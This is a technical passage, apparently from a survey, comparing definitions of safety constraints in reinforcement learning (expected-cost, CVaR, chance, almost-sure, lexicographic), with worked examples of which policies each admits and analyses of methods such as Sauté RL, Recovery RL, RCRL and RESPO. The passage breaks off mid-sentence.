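A policy that observes only the robot's surroundings may be unable to use a whole-episode cost budget well. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with two routes to a goal that cross. Suppose the first route has a cost of 20 before the crossing and 5 after it, and the second has a cost of 5 before and 20 after. Each route fits a budget of 25, but a robot that switches from the first to the second incurs 40, which exceeds it. The robot is in the same place at the crossing whichever route it took, so it needs to know how much cost it has already incurred.

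Sauté RL, the method that Sootla and colleagues designed for almost-sure constraints, supplies this information through a budget state $z$. It starts at the budget, and each step subtracts the cost:

$$z_0 = d, \qquad z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - c_t}{\gamma}.$$

The policy receives $z$ along with its other inputs. The method also changes the reward, written here with the signs reversed because the original minimises a task cost:

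$$\tilde r_t = \begin{cases} r_t & \text{if } z_t \ge 0,\\ -n & \text{if } z_t < 0. \end{cases}$$

With no discounting and a budget of 25, costs of 10, 12 and 6 reduce the remaining budget $z$ from 25 to 15, then 3, then $-3$. The agent then receives a reward of $-n$ on every step, because $z$ can't rise again. A wrapper around the environment tracks $z$ and changes the reward, so an ordinary algorithm such as PPO can do the training. The method has no cost critic or penalty weight $\lambda$ to inspect, so a reader has to identify its definition of safety from the altered reward.

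Dividing by $\gamma$ keeps the update rule the same at every step, but it also makes the remaining budget grow when the agent incurs no cost. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a budget of 25 grows to about 3,800 after 500 steps without cost. A robot with a maximum cost of 1 per step could not use that up in the rest of a 1,000-step episode. The Sauté experiments avoid this by setting $\gamma = 1$.

Three theorems support the construction. The first shows that in environments without randomness, the constrained problem, its Lagrangian version and the infinite-penalty problem all have the same optimal policies. The third shows that in random environments, an optimal policy for the infinite-penalty problem also solves the almost-sure problem if its expected task cost is finite. This holds because any positive probability of exceeding the safety budget, multiplied by an infinite penalty, would make the expectation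 infinite.

Training can't use an infinite penalty, so the second theorem covers finite penalties $n$. Under mild conditions on the costs, actions and transitions, an optimal policy needs only the current state and $z$. As $n$ grows, the optimal value converges to that of the infinite-penalty problem.

Extra reward can still outweigh a finite penalty, like the collision fine. Suppose a shortcut earns 10 extra reward and has a 1% chance of exhausting the budget with 100 steps to go. Ignoring discounting and the reward lost on those steps, the expected penalty is $0.01 \times 100 \times n = n$, so the shortcut increases the expected total whenever $n$ is below 10. If the chance is one in a million, it does so whenever $n$ is below 100,000. With finitely many states and actions, some finite $n$ is large enough whenever an admissible policy exists, but how large depends on probabilities that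 the experimenter rarely knows. Sootla and colleagues acknowledge that a large $n$ may approximate the strict problem poorly in some settings. In their tests, extreme values of $n$ produced more outlying episodes, which they attribute to numerical problems.

A method with a budget state can have either an expected-cost or an almost-sure constraint. Simmer, the method in the second paper by Sootla and colleagues, uses the same $z$ with both. The expected-cost version computes the mean over a batch of episodes, while the almost-sure version computes the maximum. Simmer also starts training with a strict budget and raises it towards the target, so the budget in a training log may not be the one the final policy must meet.

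### The smallest budget that can guarantee safety

Some budgets are too small for any policy to guarantee. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, show how to find out which ones, for environments with finitely many states and actions where each step causes either no damage or one unit. Their minimal budget $k_*(s,a)$ is the smallest remaining budget with which an agent can take action $a$ in state $s$ and still be certain of not overspending, provided it acts well afterwards. It satisfies

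$$k_*(s,a) = \max_{s' :\, p(s' \mid s,a) > 0} \Bigl[\, D(s,a,s') + \min_{a'} k_*(s',a') \Bigr],$$

where $D$ is 1 if the transition can cause damage and 0 otherwise. The minimum is there because the agent chooses its next action. The maximum is there because the agent doesn't choose the next state, and a guarantee has to cover the worst state that can follow.

Suppose a shortcut leads to the goal 999 times in 1,000, and otherwise to rough ground that always causes three units of damage. A detour always causes one unit. The minimal budgets are three units for the shortcut and one for the detour, so an agent with two units left in its damage budget must take the detour. An expected-cost method would compare mean damages of 0.003 and 1 and choose the shortcut.

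The probability $p$ enters the recursion only through the condition $p > 0$, so the minimal budgets depend only on which transitions are possible. They would still be 3 and 1 if the chance of rough ground rose from 0.001 to 0.5. To compute $k_*$, the algorithm of Castellano and colleagues sets every entry to zero and applies the right-hand side repeatedly until nothing changes. A policy is admissible exactly when it never takes an action whose minimal budget exceeds the remaining budget. If every action in the starting state needs more than $d$, no policy is admissible.

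An agent that doesn't know the transitions can sample them. If every possible transition has a probability of at least $\mu$, then

$$N \ge \frac{1}{\mu}\,\ln\frac{2|\mathcal S|^2|\mathcal A|}{\delta}$$

samples of each state-action pair reveal all of them with probability at least $1-\delta$. With 100 states, four actions and $\delta = 0.05$, that is about 1,400 samples per pair for $\mu = 0.01$ and 14,000 for $\mu = 0.001$. Castellano and colleagues call this efficient, since detecting a transition takes less data than estimating its probability accurately. But the number grows in proportion to how rare the rarest transition is, and the method needs a simulator that can start from any state. A dangerous transition that never appears in the sample can make the computed budget too low, and the guarantee then fails.

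### Making violations as unlikely as possible

A minimal-probability objective has two stages. The first finds the lowest probability of a violation that any policy can achieve:

$$p^* = \min_\pi \Pr\nolimits_\pi(\text{violation}).$$

The second maximises the expected return $J_R(\pi)$ among the policies whose violation probability is $p^*$. Problems with strictly ranked goals like these are called lexicographic because dictionaries order words the same way, comparing second letters only when the first letters match. In the example below, a violation means incurring any cost.

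| Policy | Chance of a violation | Mean return |
|---|---|---|
| X | 2% | 10 |
| Y | 2% | 14 |
| Z | 3% | 50 |

If these are the only policies, the objective selects Y. A chance constraint with $\delta = 5\%$ would select Z, which has more than three times Y's return and one more violation per hundred episodes.

Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, derive this ordering from assumptions about preferences. Standard utility theory assumes continuity, which means that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. They drop this assumption for one unsafe outcome, so that any chance of it makes a gamble worse than every safe gamble. The remaining axioms then imply that the agent compares probabilities of safety first and uses reward only to break ties. In general, such preferences cannot be represented by a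 single reward number. They concede that goals which rule out any trade-off may be uncommon in practice.

This version gives an unsafe outcome the utility pair $(-1, 0)$, so any reward the agent earned before the violation is not counted. Two policies with the same violation probability could therefore rank in the opposite order in a normal results table if it reported the mean return over all episodes, which includes that reward.

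Shakerinava and colleagues also prove that one deterministic policy is optimal from every starting state, whereas an expected-cost constraint may require random actions. Their proof assumes that every multiplier on future utility is below 1, but their multiplier for the probability of safety is exactly 1. The theorem as stated therefore covers only a discounted version, in which later violations count for less.

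### Learning to predict a violation

Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, train a critic to estimate the probability of a future violation, which in their case means entering an unsafe state. The cost $c_t$ is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 elsewhere, and each episode ends at its first violation. The critic learns

$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s_t,a_t) = c_t + (1-c_t)\,\gamma_{\text{risk}}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[Q_{\text{risk}}(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\bigr].$$

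An episode can contain at most one violation, so its total cost is 0 or 1, and the mean total cost is the probability of a violation. This equality is exact only for $\gamma_{\text{risk}} = 1$. With $\gamma_{\text{risk}} = 0.99$, a violation that is certain to happen in 100 steps has an estimated risk of about 0.37.

Recovery RL uses the critic to switch between two policies. A task policy, trained only for reward, proposes an action. If the estimated risk of that action exceeds a threshold $\varepsilon_{\text{risk}}$, a recovery policy acts instead. The recovery policy minimises the estimated probability of a violation, though this estimate is discounted and subject to the critic's errors. The stated problem for the complete method, however, is to maximise reward while keeping the risk below the threshold. This is a chance constraint, so the agent may take avoidable risks up to $\varepsilon_{\text{risk}}$.

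Ending episodes at the first violation can also change which definition of safety other methods enforce. If a violation has a cost of 1 and costs are not discounted, an expected-cost constraint with a budget of 0.05 is the same as a chance constraint at 5%. The same code would enforce a different definition in an environment where episodes continue after a violation.

### Lexicographic learning

*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) presents two families of algorithms that accept any ranked list of objectives. One family learns a separate value estimate for each objective. In every state, it keeps the actions that come within a small tolerance of the best on the first objective, then picks the best of those on the second. The other family adjusts a policy with penalty weights, much as a Lagrangian method does, but compares the first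 objective with the best value found in training, minus a tolerance, instead of a fixed budget. The user therefore doesn't need to know beforehand how safe the environment allows a policy to be.

The tolerance weakens the guarantee. For finite environments, Skalse and colleagues prove that the first family finds a lexicographically optimal policy if the tolerance is smaller than the smallest gap between the values of different actions, which nobody knows in advance. For any tolerance $\varepsilon$, the loss on the first objective can be as large as $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. If that objective were a probability of safety, a tolerance of 0.01 at $\gamma = 0.99$ would give a bound of 1, which every policy satisfies.

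Whether these algorithms minimise the probability of a violation depends on the first objective. In the safety experiments, that objective was expected cumulative cost, which is only a proxy for the probability of a violation. Suppose one policy has a cost of 100 in 1% of episodes, another has a cost of 2 in 20% of episodes, and neither has any cost otherwise. The first has a mean cost of 1 and the second 0.4, so minimising expected cumulative cost selects the second policy, even though it causes violations in 20 times as many episodes.

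The first stage can also fail. In one experiment, which simulated a road junction with dense traffic, every algorithm had roughly as many collisions as an agent acting at random, yet all of them still improved their reward. Skalse and colleagues describe this as failing gracefully, but it is a warning for anyone comparing methods. A lexicographic method can return a policy with a good reward whose risk is far above the lowest achievable.

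### Reachability methods

Reachability methods, which come from control theory, look for the feasible set, the states from which some policy can avoid every future violation. A car speeding toward an obstacle is outside this set once it is too close to stop in time.

*Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2022) assumes that the environment has no randomness after the start. From starting states inside the feasible set, its method, RCRL, maximises reward subject to a limit at every step. From other starting states, it minimises the size of the worst violation. This is compatible with minimising the probability of a violation because the environment is deterministic. A policy that meets the constraint from every feasible start violates it only from starts where violation is unavoidable, so its violation probability is already as low as possible.

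Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, extend the idea to random environments with a method called RESPO. It learns an estimate $p(s)$ of the probability that a violation will follow from state $s$, where a violation is any cost at all. The policy does not minimise this estimate, however. Its update gives reward the weight $1-p$ and discounted cumulative cost the weight $\lambda(1-p)+p$, so the weight of cost relative to reward is

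$$\lambda + \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The second term is 0 where the agent can stay safe, 1 at $p = 0.5$ and 9 at $p = 0.9$. Predicted risk therefore determines how much weight the policy gives to cost, but the policy reduces cumulative cost rather than the predicted risk itself. Even the "optimal" violation probability in the theory is that of the policy with the lowest cumulative cost, which need not have the lowest probability of a violation.

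Ganai and colleagues chose cumulative cost because it reflects both how often violations happen and how large they are, which gives the algorithm more to learn from. They object that RCRL's measure ignores any improvement that leaves the worst violation unchanged, so an agent could accumulate smaller violations without limit. Their argument for the proxy is reasonable, but using it means that a test of violation probability would not measure what RESPO optimises.

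### When no policy is fully safe

If X, Y and Z are the only policies available, an almost-sure constraint with a budget of zero has no solution, so it gives no reason to prefer Y to Z. In the Sauté theory, all three policies would have an infinite expected penalty. The minimal-probability objective still selects Y. If a fully safe policy exists, $p^*$ is zero and the two definitions select the same policies, provided they count the same events as violations.

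Algorithms for almost-sure constraints still return some policy when the problem has no solution, and which one depends on the details of training. With a large finite $n$, Sauté RL mainly reduces the expected time spent over budget. Suppose one policy goes over budget at step 100 of 1,000 in 10% of episodes, and another does so at step 900 in 50% of episodes. Without discounting, the first averages 90 steps over budget per episode and the second averages 50, so Sauté RL would select the second, even though it violates the constraint in five times as many episodes.

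Wachi and colleagues handle the problem with an emergency stop. Their algorithm, MASE, lists the actions whose estimated cost, plus a margin for uncertainty, is within the current limit. If the remaining limit is 0.1 and every action costs 0.5, the list is empty. The agent then stops and returns to the start, and training penalises the action that led to the stop. The safety guarantee holds with high probability, not certainty, and it assumes that a stop is always possible. A comparison should count these stops, because they lower the episode cost by cutting episodes short.

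In RCRL, the penalty weight for an infeasible state would grow without limit, because the constraint can never hold there. Yu and colleagues cap the weight, so a weight that stays at the cap is a useful sign that the state is infeasible.

The table lists what each method reduces when violations are unavoidable, and when this amounts to minimising their probability.

| Method | What it reduces | When this minimises the probability of a violation |
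|---|---|---|
| Recovery RL (recovery policy) | Estimated discounted risk | No discounting and an accurate critic |
| Skalse and colleagues' safety experiments | Expected cumulative cost | Episodes end at the first violation, which costs 1, and nothing is discounted |
| RCRL | Size of the worst violation | Deterministic environment, and no violations from any feasible start |
| RESPO | Discounted cumulative cost | As for RCRL |
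| Sauté RL with large $n$ | Expected time over budget | Episodes end when the budget runs out, with one undiscounted penalty |

### A checklist for an unfamiliar paper

These questions are enough to classify most methods:

1. What number does an episode produce? It may be a total cost, the largest cost of any step, or a 1 for a violation and a 0 otherwise. Note any discounting.
2. Does the episode end at the first violation? If so, a mean cost may really be a probability.
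3. What does the formula restrict: the mean cost, the mean of the worst episodes, or the probability of a violation? If that probability must be zero, or if costs that can't be negative must have a mean of zero, the constraint is almost-sure.
4. Who sets the threshold? If training looks for the lowest attainable value, the method is lexicographic. It has a minimal-probability objective only if that value is the probability of a violation.
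5. What do the critic, the penalty update and any altered reward compute? If training uses a different quantity from the stated constraint, record both, as with the substitute cost that Mestres and colleagues used for their robots.
6. Which settings weaken the definition? Look for a finite penalty, a discount factor below 1, a tolerance or a confidence level.
7. What does the agent do when no safe action is left?

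*Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) is a good test because the answers to questions 1, 3 and 4 suggest an expected-cost constraint, although the paper's vocabulary suggests an almost-sure one. It presents a method for offline reinforcement learning, which trains only on recorded data. The method has a budget state, and its feasible set consists of pairs of a state and a remaining budget, both of which suggest an almost-sure constraint. But the method uses the budget to enforce the cost constraint of the original constrained Markov decision process, which in the standard form keeps the mean total cost below a threshold set by the user.

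The answer to Question 5 could change the result. One function sets the initial budget from the starting state and the user's limit, and another updates it after every step. The general definition leaves both functions open and allows the budget to track quantities other than the remaining allowed cost. If the update subtracts each cost as it occurs, and the policy takes only actions that keep the budget non-negative whatever happens next, every episode stays within the limit. The method then enforces an almost-sure constraint, which is stricter than its stated target. If the budget instead tracks a prediction of the average future cost, individual episodes can still exceed the limit. A comparison should therefore list the method as "expected cost, enforced through a budget state" and include the two functions that the tested version uses.

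## Working out which policies each definition allows

Sometimes every policy that satisfies one definition of safety also satisfies a looser one. If a method succeeds in training a policy to satisfy the stricter definition, that policy also satisfies the looser one, but it may earn less reward than the looser definition would have allowed.

The relations below assume that the definitions use the same cost function, the same budget $d$ and the same method of adding up costs to get the episode cost $C$. The discounting must also match, because even a strict limit on discounted costs can allow large undiscounted costs.

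### Which constraints imply which

If a policy satisfies the almost-sure constraint, the cost of an episode is at most $d$ with probability 1, so the mean cost of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes is also at most $d$. The policy therefore satisfies the CVaR constraint for every value of $\alpha$.

A CVaR constraint in turn implies the expected-cost constraint. Split the episodes into the worst fraction $\alpha$ and the rest:

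$$\mathbb{E}[C] = \alpha \cdot \text{CVaR}_\alpha(C) + (1-\alpha)\cdot(\text{mean cost of the rest}).$$

The CVaR is the mean cost of the worst group of episodes. No other episode has a higher cost than those in this group, so the mean cost of the rest is at most the CVaR. The overall mean lies between these two means, so if the CVaR is within the budget, the overall mean is too. Keswani and colleagues use the same split to show that a penalty driven by the CVaR always rises at least as fast as one driven by the mean. *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization* (Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev, 2008) adds that the CVaR is strictly larger than the mean unless the cost never varies.

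A policy that satisfies the CVaR constraint also exceeds the budget $d$ in less than a fraction $\alpha$ of episodes. Otherwise, every episode in its worst fraction $\alpha$ would have a cost above $d$, so their mean would also be above $d$ and violate the constraint. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* relies on this implication when it describes CVaR as a safe approximation of a chance constraint.

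Meeting a CVaR constraint at level $\alpha$ guarantees meeting a chance constraint with the same budget only if the chance constraint's level $\delta$ is at least $\alpha$. For example, a policy with a cost of 30 in 8% of episodes and zero in the rest has a CVaR of 24 at $\alpha = 0.1$, which is within a budget of 25. But it fails a chance constraint at $\delta = 0.05$, because it exceeds the budget in more than 5% of episodes.

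Satisfying a chance constraint doesn't guarantee satisfying an expected-cost constraint, or vice versa. Suppose both use a budget of 25, and the chance constraint allows episodes to exceed it with probability at most $\delta = 0.05$. A policy that has a cost of 26 in 96% of episodes and zero in the rest has a mean cost of 24.96, so it satisfies the expected-cost constraint but violates the chance constraint. A policy that has a cost of 1,000 in 4% of episodes and zero in the rest satisfies the chance constraint, but its mean cost is 40.

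| A policy that satisfies | Expected cost | CVaR at $\alpha$ | Chance at $\delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost-sure constraint | always satisfies | always satisfies | always satisfies |
| CVaR constraint at $\alpha$ | always satisfies | – | always satisfies if $\alpha \le \delta$ |
| Expected-cost constraint | – | may fail | may fail |
| Chance constraint at $\delta$ | may fail | may fail | – |

A chance constraint can be written as an expected-cost constraint on a different cost. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* defines an indicator that is 1 when the episode cost exceeds the budget and 0 otherwise. The mean of this indicator is the probability of a violation, so limiting that mean to at most $\delta$ gives the chance constraint. The usual expected-cost constraint limits the mean of the episode cost instead.

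In the last column of the table, a violation means a cost *above* the budget. Chow and colleagues also count a cost equal to the budget. Under their rule, a policy that always costs exactly 25 per episode satisfies the almost-sure constraint, but every one of its episodes counts as a violation under the chance constraint. Step costs of 0 or 1 give whole-number totals, so such ties can be common.

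### Five policies and five different choices

Suppose an environment offers only the five policies below. Their letters don't match those in the earlier two-policy example. The budget is 25, the chance level is $\delta = 0.05$, and the CVaR covers the worst 10% of episodes, as it does when Tetteh and Fleming classify a policy as safe in the tail.

| Policy | Reward | Episode cost | Mean cost | CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$ | Chance of exceeding 25 | Chance of any cost |
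|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 (80%) or 120 (20%) | 24 | 120 | 20% | 20% |
| B | 9 | 0 (96%) or 1,000 (4%) | 40 | 400 | 4% | 4% |
| C | 8 | 5 (98%) or 100 (2%) | 6.9 | 24 | 2% | 100% |
| D | 7 | 20 (always) | 20 | 20 | 0% | 100% |
| E | 5 | 0 (99%) or 60 (1%) | 0.6 | 6 | 1% | 1% |

Each definition first removes the policies that it doesn't allow and then picks the highest reward among the others:

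| Definition | Admissible policies | Best of them |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost at most 25 | A, C, D, E | A |
| At most a 5% chance of exceeding 25 | B, C, D, E | B |
| CVaR at most 25 | C, D, E | C |
| Never above 25 | D | D |
| Lowest possible chance of any cost | E | E |

Five methods that each solved their own problem perfectly would return five different policies. A would have the highest reward among the policies with a mean cost of at most 25, and only B would exceed that limit.

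The CVaR column gives the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes, which may not all cost the same. For B, they are the 4% of episodes that cost 1,000 and another 6% that cost nothing, so the CVaR is $(0.04 \times 1{,}000 + 0.06 \times 0)/0.1 = 400$. For C, it is $(0.02 \times 100 + 0.08 \times 5)/0.1 = 24$. Sarykalin and colleagues warn that many people instead average only the costs above the percentile where the tail begins, which is wrong when many episodes share the same cost. That shortcut gives 100 for C and 60 for E, which would rule out both.

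Averaging the costs *at or above* the percentile can underestimate CVaR, which makes a policy look safer than it is. Suppose a policy incurs a cost of 500 in 4% of episodes and nothing otherwise. The 90th percentile is 0, so every episode is at or above it, and the average is the overall mean of 20. The true CVaR is 200. Safe policies often have many episodes with no cost, so this error is likely to matter in practice.

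The selected policy depends on the threshold as much as on the type of constraint. The CVaR constraint selects A when $\alpha$ is at least 0.96, as the expected-cost constraint does. It selects C when $\alpha$ is between 0.095 and 0.96, and D when $\alpha$ is below 0.095, as the almost-sure constraint does. The chance constraint selects A when $\delta$ is at least 20%, B from 4% up to 20%, C from 2% up to 4%, and D below 2%. A paper that reports "a CVaR method" without giving $\alpha$ therefore doesn't specify which policy the method should find.

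Policy B is admissible only under the chance constraint, which ignores the size of a violation. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) describes a related problem, in which controllers cause violations because doing so improves their performance. Once a run is unsafe, the chance constraint does not discourage further unsafe behaviour, so the controller can use the permitted violations to save effort. In the paper's simplest test environment, the standard controller had an average running cost (a performance measure where lower is better) of 16.38 in safe runs and 0.96 in unsafe ones. The averages imply that about 42% of runs were unsafe, far more than a 5% risk level would allow. The paper proposes optimising performance only over the runs that stay safe. In the same environment, this raised the average running cost of unsafe runs to 6.85 and left that of safe runs almost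 unchanged, at 16.23.

The minimal-probability objective picks E because a violation here means any cost at all. If it meant a cost above the budget of 25, the objective would pick D, which never exceeds that budget. The choice also depends on which policies are available. Without E, the objective would pick B, which has the lowest chance of any cost (4%) but the highest mean cost and the highest worst-case cost of the four remaining policies. This objective therefore does not belong at the strict end of a scale from expected-cost to almost-sure definitions.

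This comparison leaves out random mixtures, in which the agent draws one of several policies at the start of each episode. Drawing A one time in 16 and B otherwise would exceed the budget in exactly 5% of episodes and earn about 9.06, slightly more than B alone. Kushwaha and colleagues note that the best policy under an expected-cost constraint may have to randomise between a few deterministic policies to use up the budget exactly. *ProSh* (2025) gives a small example with a limit of 0.5, where the best policy chooses each of two actions half the time. One of the resulting paths has a cost above 0.5, so a method that tracks the budget within each episode would rule that path out.

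### A budget of zero

At $d = 0$ the expected-cost, CVaR and almost-sure constraints allow exactly the same policies. At any budget, the almost-sure constraint implies the CVaR constraint, which implies the expected-cost constraint. At $d = 0$ the expected-cost constraint also implies the almost-sure constraint, because non-negative costs with a mean of zero must be zero with probability 1. Only this last implication requires costs to be non-negative.

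*SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) replaces the requirement that a policy never enter an unsafe state with an equivalent requirement that existing algorithms can handle, which is that the expected discounted cost be zero. Discounting preserves the equivalence because a positive cost remains positive after it is discounted.

They also argue against positive limits such as 25 where any cost means a catastrophe. A positive limit suits wear or battery use, but no number of serious collisions is acceptable, and they think using a positive limit there confuses the problem statement with an algorithm setting. This is a fair criticism of how the field uses 25, but it doesn't apply to every task, because some of the simulated costs are closer to wear than to catastrophe.

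The expected-cost, CVaR and worst-case constraints are equivalent only when the budget is zero. With a budget of 0.1, a policy that costs 10 in 1% of episodes and nothing in the rest satisfies the expected-cost constraint, but its CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$ is 1 and its highest cost is 100 times the budget. If costs are discounted, a total near zero can also include accidents late in the episode, because they add little to it.

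At $d = 0$, a chance constraint remains looser than the other three constraints unless $\delta$ is also zero. None of the five policies above has zero cost with certainty, so the other three constraints reject them all, while a chance constraint with $\delta = 5\%$ still accepts B and E.

Methods that allow the same policies don't necessarily produce the same results, either. Wagner and colleagues describe a small environment where the best path passes through a state in which one action is safe and another is not. Under a zero budget, CPO first reduces cost as fast as it can, so it learns to avoid that state before it has learned to act safely there. If it starts by heading towards the state half the time, its reward can never exceed half of the best possible. SB-TRPO requires only a fraction of the achievable cost reduction at each update, so it can learn the safe action instead.

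### When no policy reaches zero

A strict constraint and a lexicographic objective lead to the same policies as long as some policy has zero cost. Shakerinava and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that has to reach a target near an unsafe region. A risk limit of zero and a lexicographic objective both make the agent go around the region. A positive limit or a penalty can let it cut through, because that path is shorter.

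If every policy incurs some cost, no policy satisfies any of the three zero-budget constraints, and the outcome depends on what a method does when its constraint can't be met. For environments with finitely many states and actions, Wagner and colleagues prove that an idealised version of their update approaches the lowest achievable mean cost. If the update requires less than the full cost reduction each time, it also approaches the highest reward available at that mean cost. This objective is lexicographic, but it first minimises the mean cost rather than the probability of a violation.

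Suppose only two policies are available. Policy F has one unsafe step in 10% of episodes, and policy G has 100 unsafe steps in 2% of episodes. Each unsafe step has a cost of 1, and all other steps have a cost of 0. The mean cost per episode is 0.1 for F and 2 for G, so minimising the mean selects F. Minimising the probability of a violation selects G, which has a fifth as many unsafe episodes. The CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$ is 1 for F and 20 for G, so minimising it also selects F.

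F is better if each unsafe step does a little more damage, and G is better if the first contact is catastrophic. Wagner and colleagues motivate their method with catastrophic failures, such as a robot colliding with a person. For such failures, the fallback to the lowest mean cost can select the wrong policy.

### Rewriting one constraint as another

The survey by Wachi and colleagues takes a more general approach. It asks when one type of constraint can stand in for another, and it defines two relations between them:

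- One problem is *transformable* into another if, for every constraint of the first type, some constraint of the second type allows exactly the same policies.
- One problem is a *conservative approximation* of another if, for every constraint of the second type, some constraint of the first type allows only policies that the original allows. It may reject some good ones.

The survey's three theorems relate constraints on whole episodes to constraints on single steps.

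| Theorem | Step-wise constraint | What it can replace | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The expected cost of each step stays within that step's limit | Limits on the expected total cost, or on the expected number of visits to unsafe states | Same policies |
| 2 | As above, without discounting | A limit on the chance of ever entering an unsafe state | Conservative approximation |
| 3 | The cost of each step stays within that step's limit with probability 1 | An almost-sure budget for the episode, or one fixed almost-sure limit for all steps | Same policies |

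The first and third theorems rest on the remaining budget before step $h$, written $\eta_h$ here, which is the budget state of Sauté RL. Costs are non-negative, so the total stays within the budget exactly when every step satisfies $c_h \le \eta_h$. Requiring $c_h \le \eta_h$ with probability 1 at every step gives Theorem 3. Taking the mean of both sides gives Theorem 1:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[c_h] \le \mathbb{E}_\pi[\eta_h] \quad \text{for every step } h.$$

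The sum in the statement of the survey's first lemma stops one step early, so an implementation that follows it would leave the last step unchecked. The proof uses the full sum.

Theorem 2 instead uses the fact that the chance of at least one unsafe step can't exceed the expected number of unsafe steps. Mestres and colleagues base their substitute cost on the same bound, and they also state that the two kinds of constraint are not equivalent.

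The idea of a conservative approximation is older than safe reinforcement learning. Nemirovski and Shapiro (2006), in *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs*, use the term for a problem that is easier to solve and whose solutions all satisfy the original chance constraint. Their method replaces the count of violations, which jumps from 0 to 1 at the budget, with a convex function that is never below it. For any $\nu < d$, this gives

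$$\Pr(C > d) \le \frac{\mathbb{E}\bigl[(C-\nu)^+\bigr]}{d-\nu}.$$

If the right-hand side is at most $\alpha$ for some $\nu$, so is the probability of a violation. Rearranging that condition gives $\nu + \mathbb{E}[(C-\nu)^+]/\alpha \le d$, which is the CVaR constraint. Nemirovski and Shapiro show that no other function in their family gives a tighter bound, so CVaR is the least conservative approximation of this kind. It still rejects some policies that satisfy the chance constraint, such as B.

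The definition of a conservative approximation sets no minimum on how many policies remain, so even a constraint that no policy can meet would qualify. Calling something a transformation is a much stronger claim, and it is the one that needs testing.

### Limits that depend on the policy

The survey introduces the step limits in both step-wise problems as fixed numbers in the constraint. Fixed numbers can't do what Theorems 1 and 3 require. Suppose a robot passes two shortcuts, each with a cost of 1, and has a total budget of 1, so it may take either shortcut but not both. The limit at each shortcut must be at least 1, because the robot may take either one. But these limits also allow the robot to take both, at a total cost of 2.

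So no list of fixed limits allows exactly the policies that the budget allows. A new cost function doesn't help if the robot's state at the second shortcut is the same whether or not it took the first, because each step-wise check still covers only one of the two choices. The example is deterministic, so it counts against both theorems if "transformed" means replacing one fixed constraint with another. Limits of 1 and 0 would give a conservative approximation, because they would keep the total within the budget but forbid the second shortcut even to a robot that had skipped the first.

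The proofs avoid this problem by letting the limits vary. In Theorem 3 the limit is $\eta_h$, which depends on the costs so far in the episode. The robot can calculate this limit, so the rewritten constraint is usable if the policy receives the remaining budget as an input. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly concludes that, in its own approach, a model that depends only on the current state and action can't reproduce an exact budget for each episode unless the state includes the accumulated cost. But adding the remaining budget as an input enlarges the set of possible policies, so the rewritten problem may have a better solution than the original.

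The earlier paper by Wachi and colleagues, on safe exploration, explicitly assumes that the agent learns each limit only when it reaches that step. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies a similar rule while a policy is running. It starts from an expected-cost budget, which doesn't make each single action safe, so it checks every proposed action against a limit derived from the remaining budget, the remaining time and other information about the situation. If that limit never exceeds the remaining budget, and every executed action meets it, each episode stays within budget, which is stricter than the original constraint on expected cost.

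In Theorem 1 the limit is $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\eta_h]$, the remaining budget averaged over all episodes the policy could produce. At the second shortcut, this limit is 0 for a policy that always takes the first shortcut and 1 for a policy that never does. The robot can't calculate it from the current episode, and an experimenter can't set it before knowing the policy. Calculating it requires estimating the policy's expected costs, which is the same work as checking the original constraint. Theorem 1 correctly restates the constraint, but it doesn't provide step limits that would hold different methods to the same expected budget.

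Theorem 2 doesn't have this weakness because it requires only inclusion, and fixed limits are enough to establish that. With $\delta = 0.05$ and 1,000 steps, a limit of 0.00005 on the chance of being unsafe at each step is sufficient.

The safe-exploration paper uses the idea of a transformation most loosely. It rewrites a limit on the expected number of unsafe visits as a constraint that must hold with probability 1. It defines the new "cost" of a step as the probability that the policy is in an unsafe state at that step, and it makes the limit depend on the policy as well. Both are fixed numbers for a given policy, so requiring the constraint to hold "with probability 1" adds no restriction. Suppose the original limit is 0.2 and a policy is in an unsafe state only at step 5, in 10% of episodes. The new cost at step 5 is 0.1 and the limit without discounting is 0.2, so the constraint holds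 with probability 1 even though one episode in ten is unsafe.

The same paper excludes ordinary expected-cost constraints from its general problem. Yet the limit on unsafe visits is one of those constraints, and constraints on other costs could be rewritten in the same way. A formula that contains "with probability 1" therefore describes an almost-sure constraint only if the cost inside it is what the agent incurs in a single episode, not an average over episodes.

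## Estimating what a stricter definition costs in reward

A stricter definition of safety allows fewer policies, and the policies it rules out may include the ones with the most reward. The *price* of the stricter definition is the reward lost in this way:

$$\text{price} = \max_{\pi \in \Pi_{\text{loose}}} J_R(\pi) \;-\; \max_{\pi \in \Pi_{\text{strict}}} J_R(\pi).$$

Both terms are exact optima for the same environment, reward and policy inputs. Among the five policies A to E, the best reward is 10 under the expected-cost constraint, 8 under the CVaR constraint and 7 under the almost-sure constraint. Replacing the expected-cost constraint with the CVaR constraint therefore lowers the best reward by 2, and replacing it with the almost-sure constraint lowers the best reward by 3.

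Adopting a stricter definition can't increase the optimal reward if every policy that satisfies it also satisfies the looser one. With the same budget, neither an expected-cost constraint nor a chance constraint implies the other, so the optimal reward can be higher under either one.

A results table contains trained policies, which usually earn less than the optimum. Call the difference between the optimum and the trained policy's reward the *shortfall*. Then

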